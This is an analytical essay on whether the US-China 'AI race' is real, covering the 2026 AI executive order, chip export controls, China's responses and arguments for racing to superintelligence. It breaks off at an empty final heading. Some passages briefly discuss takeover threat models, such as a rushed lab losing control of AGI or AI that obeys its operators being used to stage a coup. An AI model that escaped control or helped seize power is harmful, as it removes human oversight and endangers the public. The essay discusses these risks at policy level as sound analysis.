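In May 2026 an argument about China delayed a federal safety measure. Anthropic had restricted access to its Mythos model that spring because of the model's hacking ability, and the White House drafted an executive order on AI and cybersecurity in response. Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, explains that companies could have voluntarily given national security agencies their most advanced models for testing up to 90 days before release. Anthropic and OpenAI both supported the plan. Trump was going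 to sign the order on May 21 in front of technology executives, but called off the ceremony a few hours beforehand, while some were still travelling to Washington.

He gave rivalry with China as his reason for postponing the order. "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," he told reporters, adding that he did not want to get in the way of that lead. Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) has a fuller version of his remarks, in which he also said that AI was bringing in "tremendous numbers of jobs" and that the order could have been a "blocker".

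People close to the decision gave other reasons. *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (Axios, 2026) quotes a source who said the main one was that Trump "just hates regulation". The same source dismissed the order as something wanted by "doomers", a mocking term for people who fear catastrophe from AI. Others in the industry asked why the Treasury, which has little experience of testing software, had a leading role.

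David Sacks, who had left his White House post in March, called Trump that morning. According to Gulf News' *Who killed Trump's AI order?*, he warned that the order would slow innovation and hurt the United States in its race with China. Kahn cites a Politico report that Sacks also feared the voluntary tests would work like a licence in practice, and that a later administration could make them compulsory. An opponent of regulation could have both fears even without competition from China.

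Trump's public reason for declining to sign the order is certain, but reports conflict about whether Musk and Zuckerberg influenced the decision. People familiar with the matter told Semafor that the two men had helped Sacks persuade the White House. Musk said this was false and that Trump had spoken to him only after declining to sign. Meta said much the same about Zuckerberg, according to The Jakarta Post's *Who killed Trump's AI order?* (2026). Axios reported that both men spoke with Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning.

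Trump signed the order on June 2, after a twelve-day delay. Pompilio's *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (2026) describes it as almost identical to a draft that had leaked in May. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR, identifies two notable changes. The government would have up to 30 days with a model instead of 90, although some in the industry had wanted 14. Officials would also have to consult the secretary of commerce. Cameron (2026), in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, still saw the order as a major change for an administration that had mostly left AI companies alone.

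The opponents therefore won a shorter review but did not stop the order. Even the 90-day version probably would not have set the United States back much in a race to AGI, although the American lead is about half a year. The review would have delayed a model's release but not the research behind it, and the company could have kept using the model to build the next one. A delay would matter more in the competition for customers, where three months can be worth a lot to a company.

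Ordinary Republicans seem less worried that testing would help China. 79% of Republican voters wanted the government to test AI models before release, according to a poll by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such rules. More than 60 supporters of Donald Trump, including his former adviser Steve Bannon, had signed a letter asking him for such tests.

### Would dropping the rules win the race?

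Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that the race is largely a fiction. Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, accepts for the sake of argument that the United States and China are competing for security, and asks whether removing safety rules would help either country. He calls the belief that it would the "Regulation Sacrifice", and finds it in Vice President JD Vance's speech at the 2025 Paris summit and in OpenAI's and Google's advice to the White House that year.

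Abiri thinks the belief depends on three assumptions:

- Speed gained by dropping rules produces a lasting lead.
- Rules slow developers down substantially.
- A faster but less regulated country is safer overall.

He disputes the idea of a lasting lead by citing Stanford's AI Index, which found that the performance gap between the best American and Chinese systems had shrunk from nine to two percent in thirteen months. If rivals can catch up within months, a country that gives up its safeguards for speed permanently loses them in exchange for a brief lead.

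This is probably the weakest part of Abiri's case, because a supporter of deregulation can use the same figures to argue that even a short delay might lose such a thin lead. Abiri also has to claim that a brief lead is not worth much, which people who expect AI to improve itself explosively deny.

Abiri argues that clear rules can help companies by reducing uncertainty about their liability. Much of the research he draws on concerns environmental regulation, and one review he cites found that such rules generally have small effects on competitiveness and can encourage cleaner inventions. Sensible AI rules could therefore plausibly cost companies little. But this evidence hardly supports his remark that environmental standards "created Tesla and BYD", since BYD, a Chinese maker of electric cars, also had years of generous state support. The comparison with AI is also limited, because a factory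 that fits a filter can keep producing, while an AI developer that has to hold back a model loses time.

*Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reaches a similar conclusion from nearly the opposite starting point. Abiri thinks the United States can accept safety rules because its lead is too fragile to be worth the sacrifice. The post argues that the country can accept them because its lead is large. It estimates that the United States has ten times as much computing power as China and is pulling further ahead, so the modest burden of safety work would not change who wins. Both could be right, since Abiri compares finished models and the post compares the chips used to make them. If so, an American official could accept most of the race narrative and still regulate.

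Abiri's strongest argument is that the US and China both become less safe when each drops its AI rules out of fear of the other. He calls this "mutually assured deregulation", after the nuclear doctrine of mutually assured destruction. In the near term, he expects unregulated AI to make cyberattacks and mass disinformation easier. Somewhat later, it could help small groups make biological weapons, which until now only a few state laboratories could do. In the long term, a hurried developer could release an AGI that nobody can control. An American lead would not protect Americans from any of these dangers, and might expose them first, because a stolen or misused American model is as dangerous as a Chinese one.

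The argument supports only rules that reduce such dangers, but companies that complain about regulation often mean rules that create paperwork without making anyone safer. The May order would pass Abiri's test fairly easily, since its purpose was to find security flaws before hackers did.

### Motive and truth

Abiri says the Regulation Sacrifice survives because it serves powerful interests, and "When the chips are down" gives many of the details. The race could still be real even if some people gain from promoting it, just as burglary is real even though alarm companies profit from talk of it.

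A motive does affect how much weight a person's word deserves. Suppose a lobbyist would warn about China 90% of the time if China were racing and 80% of the time if it were not. If someone initially thought the two equally likely, the warning should raise their estimate that China is racing to only about 53%. The lobbyist's word therefore provides very little evidence either way. Finding out whether China is racing requires looking at China, as Ó hÉigeartaigh does in "The most dangerous fiction". The 2026 paper can explain why a false story might spread, but it cannot show that the story is false.

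Actions that go against the speaker's own interests are stronger evidence of sincerity. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped selling its models to Chinese-controlled companies worldwide, and an executive told the *Financial Times* that this would cost it revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. The policy also keeps useful tools away from competitors, so it was not purely a sacrifice, but it is hard to dismiss as a slogan. Liu accepts that some advocates are "true believers with legitimate concerns". Others have no product to sell. For example, the R Street Institute's *America Can Still Lose the AI Race* warns of a "techno-authoritarian" world order led by China and wants the United States to work more closely with its allies. Sincere advocates can still be mistaken, as Szilard was when he feared a German bomb.

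The same test applies to the critics. Hashim edits Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. The foundation also funded CSET and RAND, which the article lists among the bodies that shaped Biden's policy, and a fellowship that placed AI specialists in Congress and federal agencies. It also funds the Tarbell Center, where Liu is a resident journalist. Liu disclosed all this in the article. If anything, these ties seem to make the criticism of those bodies more credible, because it embarrasses the publication's own funder. They give more reason for caution about what the article says on regulation, because the foundation has long supported work on AI safety and many of its grantees want stricter rules. Ó hÉigeartaigh has a stake too, because he has spent years building joint projects with Chinese colleagues.

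On the evidence in Liu's article, Silicon Valley amplified Washington's fear of China and directed it towards AI but did not create it, so the title's claim that the industry "sold" Washington the race may overstate its role. Companies repeated the story and profited from it. But by 2018 the Trump administration had already named China a strategic competitor and begun a trade war over technology, so lobbyists may have talked about China because officials were already receptive. Samm Sacks's remark about attaching the word China to anything fits this reading well.

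By autumn 2026 the race story no longer depended on the industry's support. In September the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI and leaders at Google backed a coordinated slowdown on safety grounds. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that Trump refused because he saw AI as a contest with China that the United States had to lead, and that his allies called the companies' fears overblown or self-serving. Eighteen months earlier, OpenAI had told the same White House that beating China was a reason to grant almost all of the company's requests.

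## Has race talk helped to create a race?

Ó hÉigeartaigh thinks the race story could become true because people act on it. According to MINT Research's *AI in War and by the Military*, he argues in "The Most Dangerous Fiction" that the story gives people an excuse to cut corners on safety and speeds up military adoption of AI. Both could happen in the United States alone. The story would create a race only if American words and actions also changed what China does.

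### How the story could come true

The claim describes a sequence that begins with American rhetoric and ends with a Chinese response. Each step needs its own evidence.

- American politicians, officials and executives say that the United States is in a race with China. Speeches, advertisements and official documents are enough to prove this.
- The talk leads the US government to adopt policies it would otherwise have rejected or delayed. An official who uses the word "race" to announce a policy does not prove this, because the government might have adopted the same policy anyway. Internal records of why a measure won support would be better evidence. So would a policy that changed when the talk changed and little else did.
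- Chinese leaders conclude, from the policies or directly from the talk, that the United States wants to hold China down. Their private discussions would be the best evidence, but outsiders mostly have to rely on public statements, which officials also write to win sympathy.
- China then does something it would not otherwise have done, and the contest becomes more intense. Signs of this would include a new goal or a jump in spending soon after an American measure.

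Even if each of the last three steps had a 70% chance of following from the one before, the whole sequence would have only about a one in three chance of being real. Race talk could also have an effect without the policy step. Its intended audience is American, as Palladium's *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* observes, but Chinese officials can hear it too.

### The first chip controls

On October 7, 2022, the US Commerce Department restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment used to make them. Within days, ChinaTalk's *New Chip Export Controls and the Sullivan Tech Doctrine with Kevin Wolf* presented the rules as part of an American plan to outpace China in the most important technologies.

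The "doctrine" came from a speech that Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had given three weeks earlier. Sullivan said the United States had once been content to stay a couple of generations ahead in certain technologies, but now needed "as large of a lead as possible" in some of them, including advanced chips. The speech is probably the best public evidence that race thinking affected policy, because Sullivan helped make the policy and described its aim before it took effect.

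OpenAI released ChatGPT almost two months after these controls, and the strongest version of the race story spread through Washington only after that. Its popularity therefore could not have caused the controls, but a few of the officials involved had thought about AGI for years, so their own beliefs may have mattered.

Nvidia responded by designing slightly weaker chips that it could still sell to China. In October 2023 the Commerce Department closed this gap. According to the law firm Paul Weiss, it added a limit on performance density, roughly a chip's computing power relative to its size, and stopped using the speed of connections between chips to decide which ones to restrict. The department also blacklisted two Chinese chip designers, Moore Threads and Biren. The British engineering body IET reported that Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, said the aim was to keep China from getting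 chips that could "fuel breakthroughs in artificial intelligence" and computers critical to its armed forces. Her explanation could reflect fear of a race to AGI or purely military concerns.

The possibility of a spiral was known at the time. Rhodium Group wrote that Washington was assuming it could tighten controls on an economically insecure China amid "an intensifying cycle of retribution" and manage the consequences through diplomacy.

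In its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have sorted every country into tiers for buying advanced chips. China's commerce ministry promised "necessary measures" the same day, according to Global Times' *China firmly opposes US new AI export control rules* (2025). The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

### Louder talk, looser controls

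The United States loosened its controls on chip sales to China in the second half of 2025 while still talking of a race, which suggests that race talk does not simply produce harsher policy. In July, the White House published its AI Action Plan, with "Winning the Race" on the cover. That same month, it let Nvidia resume selling the H20 chip to China, three months after stopping the sales, as Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. After meeting Xi Jinping that autumn, President Trump said he would also allow sales of the much stronger H200, and in January 2026 the government began to consider applications one by one. It also arranged to collect a 25% tariff on the chips as they passed through the United States.

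Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. Records released by a House committee show licences for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026. The records list them as "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026).

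Since the race story could justify either policy, Nvidia's lobbying and the trade talks with Beijing seem to have mattered more.

Policy changed again on November 16, 2026, when the Commerce Department issued a rule against a common way around the controls, in which Chinese companies rent computing power from data centres abroad. The department's export-control bureau called the technology "super intelligence" in its announcement, the term Trump had ordered agencies to use, and said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule (BIS, 2026).

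The rule took effect on November 19. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides Chinese companies with more than a set amount of computing power. The threshold is roughly the computing power of 760 H200 chips, far too little to train a leading model. Exporters also need licences to ship advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, though many American companies operating there are exempt. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also formally cancelled most of the AI Diffusion Rule. The public can comment on the new rule until January 19, 2027.

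Political Wire's *Commerce Moves to Crack Down On Chip Exports* (2026) quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report that called the rule "long-awaited". On November 17, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that the company had stopped shipping H200s and related chips to China, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent.

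### One word on television

The clearest case of American words affecting Chinese conduct came in July 2025, just after Washington had relaxed an export control. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told CNBC that the United States wanted to sell China enough chips to get its developers "addicted to the American technology stack". Phenomenal World reports that the remark angered Chinese officials so much that they quickly told developers not to buy the H20 chip. "Addicted" was especially offensive in China, where people remember that Britain forced the country to accept opium in the nineteenth century.

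American policy had just become friendlier, so a new American restriction cannot explain the reaction. But Chinese regulators had other reasons to discourage purchases, including concern about hidden weaknesses in the chips and a wish to find customers for Chinese chipmakers. Lutnick's remarks may have given them an occasion to do what they already wanted to do. He was also talking about making China dependent, which is a different threat from beating it to AGI.

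China's reaction to the Action Plan is harder to judge. Three days after the plan came out, China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization at a conference in Shanghai. The Phenomenal World article treats the proposal as a response to the plan, but diplomats could hardly have prepared it in three days. The article also describes the proposal as a variation on China's older programme of building infrastructure abroad.

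Chinese officials complain mostly about US actions. When the United States issued its rule on remote access to advanced chips in November 2026, the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun accused it of stretching the idea of national security and suppressing China's high-tech industries, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The dispute came days before a planned summit between Xi and Trump, according to Stanciuc's *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs* (2026). Neither ministry objected to the word "race" in these statements.

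Beijing sometimes attacks American rhetoric, particularly what it calls a "cold war mentality", but usually while condemning a policy. If the controls worry Chinese leaders more than the slogans do, the critics' claim depends heavily on showing that race talk helped to produce the controls.

### A drive that began before the controls

China's effort to make its own chips began before the controls. The government set up a national chip fund of about 139 billion yuan in 2014, eight years before Biden's first restrictions. A second fund in 2019 was 47% larger, at about 204 billion yuan, and a third in 2024 was 69% larger than the second, at 344 billion. This is consistent with some acceleration after 2022, but a new fund every five years looks more like a long-term programme than an emergency response.

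Earlier American restrictions had already strengthened the case for self-reliance. In 2015 the US government refused to let Intel supply processors to four Chinese supercomputing centres because it believed they did work related to nuclear weapons. A year later China unveiled the world's fastest supercomputer, built with Chinese processors. Its designers had started well before the ban, but the ban made the value of their work clearer. In 2018 the US government cut off the Chinese telecoms company ZTE from American parts for about three months, and ZTE had to halt its main operations. Neither restriction had anything to do with a race to AGI, so American controls can encourage Chinese self-reliance without any talk of an AI race.

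The 2022 controls probably affected Chinese companies more than the government's aims. Nvidia's chips were better and had familiar software, so Chinese developers had little commercial reason to choose a domestic supplier until Washington made the supply of the best foreign chips unreliable. James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that domestic chips dominated the Chinese market by August 2026. MERICS, a German research institute that studies China, reports that Beijing also worries about losing access to foreign capital and the world's software communities. MERICS expects Chinese developers to look for partners outside the United States.

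China did not go back to buying American chips as it had before when Washington relaxed the controls. Kessler told Congress in July 2026 that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s so far, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). The next month Beijing let ByteDance and Tencent import some, but James reports that most of each company's US-approved quota, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside mainland China. By November about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports, and several large internet companies had received only about 10,000 each.

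This could mean the controls did lasting damage to trust. A government whose supply has been cut off once may not want to depend on that supplier again, whatever the supplier later offers. It could also mean that China always intended to replace Nvidia and now has chips good enough to do so. Before 2022 Beijing let its companies buy Nvidia's best chips freely, which favours the first explanation, although few adequate Chinese chips were available then. The controls probably sped up an old policy and made it harder to reverse.

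The chip controls may also have made China less able to race while making it keener to compete. A restriction can slow a company down without stopping it, and DeepSeek's founder had complained of this. Phenomenal World leaves out this possibility when it poses a dilemma for supporters of the controls: either DeepSeek built its strong 2025 model without banned chips, so the ban did not matter, or it obtained them illegally, so the ban failed. If the controls both motivate China and limit it, their net effect could be to intensify a race or to weaken it.

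American policy has helped to intensify a real and costly contest over supply chains. But four years after the first controls, the Chinese government still has no visible crash programme for AGI.

### China's own export controls

China's restrictions on technology exports are a more direct test of the last step, because some came soon after American measures. The law firm Clifford Chance points out that China first put AI technologies on its export-control list on August 28, 2020, three weeks after President Trump issued an executive order aimed at the Chinese-owned app TikTok. One of the new entries covered technology that uses data analysis to push personalised content, which would include the system that chooses TikTok's videos.

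China does not always retaliate in kind, though. In December 2022, two months after the first American chip controls, it published a draft that would have loosened its restrictions on AI technology.

The exchange in the autumn of 2025 was much faster. On September 29 the United States extended its restrictions to companies in which blacklisted firms held a combined stake of at least 50%. The trade scholar Cui recounts in *Facts and Analysis of the Recent U.S.–China Dispute over Export Controls* that ten days later China's commerce ministry announced new measures, including controls on rare earths, which are metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. After Xi and Trump met on October 30, the two governments suspended these measures for a year.

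The Chinese rules also resembled American ones. The United States claims authority over some goods made abroad if they contain American parts or depend on American technology. Mayer Brown (2025), another law firm, found similar terms in China's October measures, which covered many commercial goods without reference to their military uses. The newsletter Geopolitechs had already concluded that American rules inspired earlier Chinese regulations of this kind. Such specific copying is good evidence that American policy influenced Chinese policy, but poor evidence that race talk did, since officials can copy a legal technique without believing in a race to AGI.

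On October 16, 2026, China proposed adding 40 technologies to its export-control list, 23 of them in AI. The proposal covers technology for large models, agents and computing clusters. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that 14 of the 40 would be banned from export and 26 restricted. The bans would cover the core technology of models trained on sensitive national data and of AI agents that serve defence or vital infrastructure.

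Chinese AI companies could still sell most of their services abroad under Beijing's proposed export controls. The controls would apply when a company installs a restricted model overseas, but not when foreigners use it through a website, an app or a programming interface, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers would be exempt. Public consultation closed on November 15. Exporters have to register certain transfers until the final rules are issued.

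The commerce ministry said it had adjusted the list routinely since 2001 and was not targeting any country, according to Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026). It said it wanted to prevent misuse, such as AI that writes malicious software to attack infrastructure. In July, people involved in the discussions had described another motive, saying regulators were asking leading companies how to stop the West from acquiring China's advanced technology and best start-ups, according to OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips*.

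The proposal fits the critics' prediction in one respect, because China is starting to guard AI technology that it once let companies share more freely. But Chinese analysts quoted by Global Times gave a reason that does not depend on American hostility. They said China used to rely on foreign technology and now exports its own, so it has more to protect. The list also includes five technologies in biomedicine and 12 for making solar panels, and a race to superintelligence does not explain why Beijing wants to keep solar technology at home.

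### The Cambridge essays

*Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (Harding, Turobov and colleagues, 2026), an anthology from the Bennett School, also claims that race talk has helped to create a race. Verity Harding, who directs the school's AI and Geopolitics Project and was DeepMind's first global head of policy, calls the arms-race framing "a self-fulfilling prophecy". She argues that if leaders believe they are in a life-or-death race and nobody knows where the finish line is, the only rule left is not to slow down or help anyone else speed up. Computer Weekly also quotes her as saying that there is no finish line.

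Harding accepts that countries will inevitably compete over AI, but she objects that the arms-race framing encourages nationalism and sidelines middle powers such as Britain. Diane Coyle adds that the framing makes a middle power's interest in AI look like a matter of choosing a side. *The AI Arms Race and economic security* (2026), a later essay from the Bennett School of Public Policy, recommends that countries address weaknesses in the infrastructure AI depends on. That is sensible advice, but China's effort to replace American chips could be described as doing just that, and many people in Washington see it as racing.

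Harding would rather compare AI to the space race, in which rivals agreed on rules. The comparison partly undermines her warning, because it shows that race talk, at least from one side, can coexist with an agreement when both sides want one. In 1967, two years before the first moon landing, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Outer Space Treaty, which bans nuclear weapons in orbit. Both were still trying to put people on the moon, although only American leaders spoke openly of a race, while Moscow kept its moon-landing programme secret.

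### What academic studies have found

He and Heeks reviewed 62 academic publications and a selection of policy papers for *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, and traced the phrase "AI Cold War" to an October 2018 article in *Wired*. Several of the works they reviewed argue that the two countries' talk and military plans reinforce each other. In one, Jinghan Zeng argues that the Chinese government also presents AI as a security matter, to mobilise local governments, companies and the public. Chinese leaders may therefore have domestic reasons to promote a contest, just as American companies have commercial ones.

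He and Heeks add that Beijing's own complaints about a "cold war mentality" have probably made the phrase more popular. Their review shows that many scholars believe in mutual reinforcement, but it does not measure the effect. A search for "AI cold war" is also likely to find people who already think the phrase matters.

In *Das gefährliche Bild des „KI-Wettrüstens“*, Schmid, Diehl and Reuter analysed 34 government strategy papers from China, the United States and the European Union. They found that all three wanted economic gains and status as well as security. The papers sometimes treated AI as a contest with one winner and sometimes as something from which everyone could gain, and they mentioned AI weapons only occasionally. The researchers prefer the term "geopolitical innovation race", and argue that nationalist talk of a race is meant to create reality as well as describe it.

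The strategy papers that Schmid and colleagues cite date from 2017 to 2021, so they can't show whether the chip controls changed Chinese aims, but they do provide a baseline for comparison. If a similar analysis of Chinese papers written since 2022 found much more about security and much less about shared gains, that would support the critics.

### Would ordinary rivalry have done the same?

A sceptic can attribute both the talk and the policies to China's rise. On this view, a dominant power fears a rising one, restricts its access to useful technology and describes the contest in dramatic terms. The talk is then a result of the rivalry, and removing it would change little. The political scientist Graham Allison has popularised a strong form of this idea, the "Thucydides trap", according to which such rivalry makes war likely. Other scholars, according to He and Heeks, dispute Allison's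 choice of historical cases and argue that international institutions can keep a change of power peaceful.

Much of the record fits the sceptic's view. American policy turned towards balancing China in 2011, years before anyone spoke of an AI cold war. The two governments also restrict trade in fields where few people talk about a race to AGI, as with the supercomputer ban, the action against ZTE and China's controls on rare earths and solar technology. Talk of an AI race took off in 2017, the same year the US security strategy named China as a strategic competitor, so the order of events cannot show which caused which.

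Rivalry is a weaker explanation for why the United States restricted these particular goods so severely. It could have restricted only chips for weapons, but it chose to restrict general-purpose chips that companies mostly use for commercial AI. Sullivan justified the change by saying the country needed the largest possible lead. The belief that AI leadership would be decisive probably made the controls broader than rivalry alone would have. A good test would be to compare technologies of similar military value and see whether governments put tighter restrictions on those that attract more race talk.

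Lawrence Freedman's essay in the Cambridge collection suggests a position between the two. According to the Bennett School of Public Policy's summary, he argues that domestic pressures can lock states into competition as much as real strategic need can. If so, rivalry may make some contest likely, while companies, elections and even a scandal at Nvidia affect how far it goes.

The evidence that American policy has influenced China is much stronger than the evidence that race talk produced that policy. A president who stopped talking about a race but kept the chip controls would probably do little to reassure Beijing. Relaxing a control may not be enough either. In 2025 Washington allowed sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, but Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's explanation of the decision on television undercut any reassurance.

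## If AI could bring lasting dominance, should the United States race for it?

Someone could agree with the Cambridge critics that China has no crash programme for AGI and still want the United States to start one. If AI will eventually let one country dominate the world, it might be safer to build it before a rival starts trying than to wait for evidence that the rival has started. Ó hÉigeartaigh also finds it plausible that AI will bring a lasting global advantage, so he cannot answer this argument by denying that premise.

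### The case for racing

The argument has four premises:

- Superintelligence would give the country that controls it a decisive strategic advantage.
- An authoritarian state would use that advantage much worse than a democracy would.
- China will try to build superintelligence once its leaders see what is at stake.
- Nobody could verify an agreement not to build it.

If all four are true, the United States cannot count on Chinese restraint or on a treaty, and its safest course is to build superintelligence first.

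Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known version of this case in June 2024 in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He used the 1991 Gulf War to show what a technological lead can do. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, and the American-led coalition had no great advantage in numbers. But the coalition was 20 to 30 years ahead in technology, with guided weapons, early stealth aircraft and better sensors. It won the ground war in 100 hours. It lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks.

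Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could open a similar gap within a few years. Billions of automated scientists, each smarter than any human, might fit a century of military progress into less than a decade. A lead of one to three years could then be as decisive as the coalition's. He expects such a lead to defeat even nuclear deterrence, which depends on a country's ability to strike back after an attack. Better sensors might find the country's submarines, tiny drones might sabotage its missiles, and robot factories might build thousands of interceptors for every surviving missile.

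Aschenbrenner fears an authoritarian winner partly because AI could remove one way that dictatorships end. Dictators have always depended on soldiers and police who might one day refuse to obey, but robots programmed for loyalty would never refuse. Without claiming to know which values are right, he prefers democracy because it can correct its mistakes, and he worries that a dictator with superintelligence could make the wrong values permanent.

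In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed an "entente strategy" for a coalition of democracies. The coalition would secure its supply of chips, build powerful AI quickly and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. It would use AI to gain military superiority and offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that supported it. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would eventually find it better to accept the offer than to compete. Amodei hoped for an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed and democracies seemed to have won. He called the plan his current guess and expected it to be very difficult.

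In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission asked Congress to act on the idea through a "Manhattan Project-like" programme. The programme would have given leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies multiyear government contracts, and the Pentagon would have given their supplies its highest priority rating. The commission expected AGI to surpass the sharpest human minds at every task.

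Dodge and Hochberg (2026) make a more recent argument that does not depend on superintelligence. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, a paper for the National Institute for Public Policy in Virginia, they treat AI as a source of economic and military strength that every great power will need. They want the United States to develop AI as fast as possible and to deny China chips, chipmaking tools, cloud access and expertise. Someone who doubts that anyone can win a race to AGI could still accept most of this. Michael Hochberg, a physicist who has founded four semiconductor companies, is a visiting scholar at Cambridge's Centre for Geopolitics, so people at Cambridge do not all agree about AI and China.

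Supporters of an American lead disagree about whether to share its benefits. Amodei compares his offer to Atoms for Peace, President Dwight Eisenhower's 1953 proposal to share nuclear materials and expertise for peaceful use. Aschenbrenner also likes the nuclear precedent, in which countries got help with peaceful technology in return for not building bombs. Dodge and Hochberg call Atoms for Peace a discouraging precedent because some of the technology and trained people ended up in weapons programmes.

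### Would superintelligence decide who dominates?

The Gulf War shows what a lead of 20 years or more can do, but it doesn't show that AI would produce such a lead. Iraq, unlike China, also had no nuclear weapons.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that dominance might depend on how far ahead a country is, not on whether it crosses a threshold first. They imagine AI progress as a series of numbered levels. A country at level 30 might dominate a rival at level 15 but not one at level 29. If so, a country could win the race to AGI and still be unable to dominate a rival close behind it.

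Rivals that can copy or steal the leader's work would also make it hard to get so far ahead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that people generally put AI companies at level two or three on a five-level security scale, on which only the top level would stop the most capable state hackers. Aschenbrenner shares this worry. He expected China to steal the key algorithms unless American laboratories quickly became much more secure, so his plan requires great secrecy as well as speed.

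Supporters of racing can reply that an intelligence explosion would turn a short lead into a long one. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of a few months might then be enough for dominance. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that such rapid progress would also make people more likely to lose control of the AI, and then no country would have the advantage.

Experts also disagree about whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that nuclear powers could protect their weapons with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. They are less confident than Fearon. They suggest that people trying to guess how a superintelligence might disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them.

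Nobody has proved or disproved that superintelligence would bring dominance. Some critics, such as the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, reject the whole idea of a race. Because the question of dominance is open, they need a further argument to persuade anyone who finds even a modest chance of Chinese dominance intolerable.

### Would an American victory protect democracy?

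Whoever controlled an AI strong enough to defeat China would also have an enormous advantage over other Americans. Katzke and Futerman point out that a company, the head of a project or a small part of the government might control it, and that any of them could find it much easier to carry out a coup. Soldiers can refuse an illegal order, but an AI would do so only if it had legal or moral principles that overrode its operators' instructions. A project in a race would be secret and rushed, so Congress and the public would have little say in those principles.

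Amodei accepts part of this in *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay that ranks the actors most likely to use AI to seize power. He puts the Chinese Communist Party first, but democracies with strong AI second and AI companies like his own fourth. He worries that because AI tools need so few people to operate them, a democratic government could get around the safeguards that stop it from turning its army on its own citizens. He still wants to arm democracies with AI, within limits, because he sees no other way to resist autocracies.

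This weakens the premise about authoritarian winners but does not refute it. Someone forced to choose could reasonably prefer an American superintelligence, which might lead to a dictatorship, to a Chinese one, which would belong to a dictatorship from the start. The critics' better reply is that nobody is forced to choose, because neither country has to build one yet.

### Would China race whatever the United States did?

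In 2024 Aschenbrenner predicted that China would make an extraordinary effort once the Communist Party "wakes up to AGI", though he did not claim that China was already racing. He compared China to Google, which seemed far behind OpenAI in late 2022 but was a serious competitor about a year and a half later. He thought China would try to catch up by building more power stations and data centres than the United States and stealing American algorithms.

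The comparison has held up fairly well for Chinese companies, which now trail American ones by about half a year. It has not held up for the Chinese government, which still shows no sign of a crash programme after more than two years of rapid AI progress. This is evidence against Aschenbrenner's prediction but does not refute it, because he gave no deadline.

*Counter-considerations on AI arms races*, a post on the forum LessWrong, says that people often make a stronger claim, that China "would race anyway". On this view, American restraint would achieve nothing and diplomacy would waste time. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that no country is certain to race regardless of what others do. An American sprint would give China a new reason to fear falling behind, and might also convince its leaders that mutual restraint was impossible. Neither writer takes a position on what the United States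 should do if it somehow knew that China would race anyway, so a supporter of racing who is nearly sure of that can set aside much of their argument.

Chinese leaders could also come to share the fears in *Qiushi*'s November 2026 article and want limits on AI. Aschenbrenner had already argued that any government that took AI's risks seriously would also see its military advantages and would not want to be months behind. Whether a worried government seeks limits or races probably depends on whether its leaders think the other side would keep a bargain.

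### Could anyone verify an agreement?

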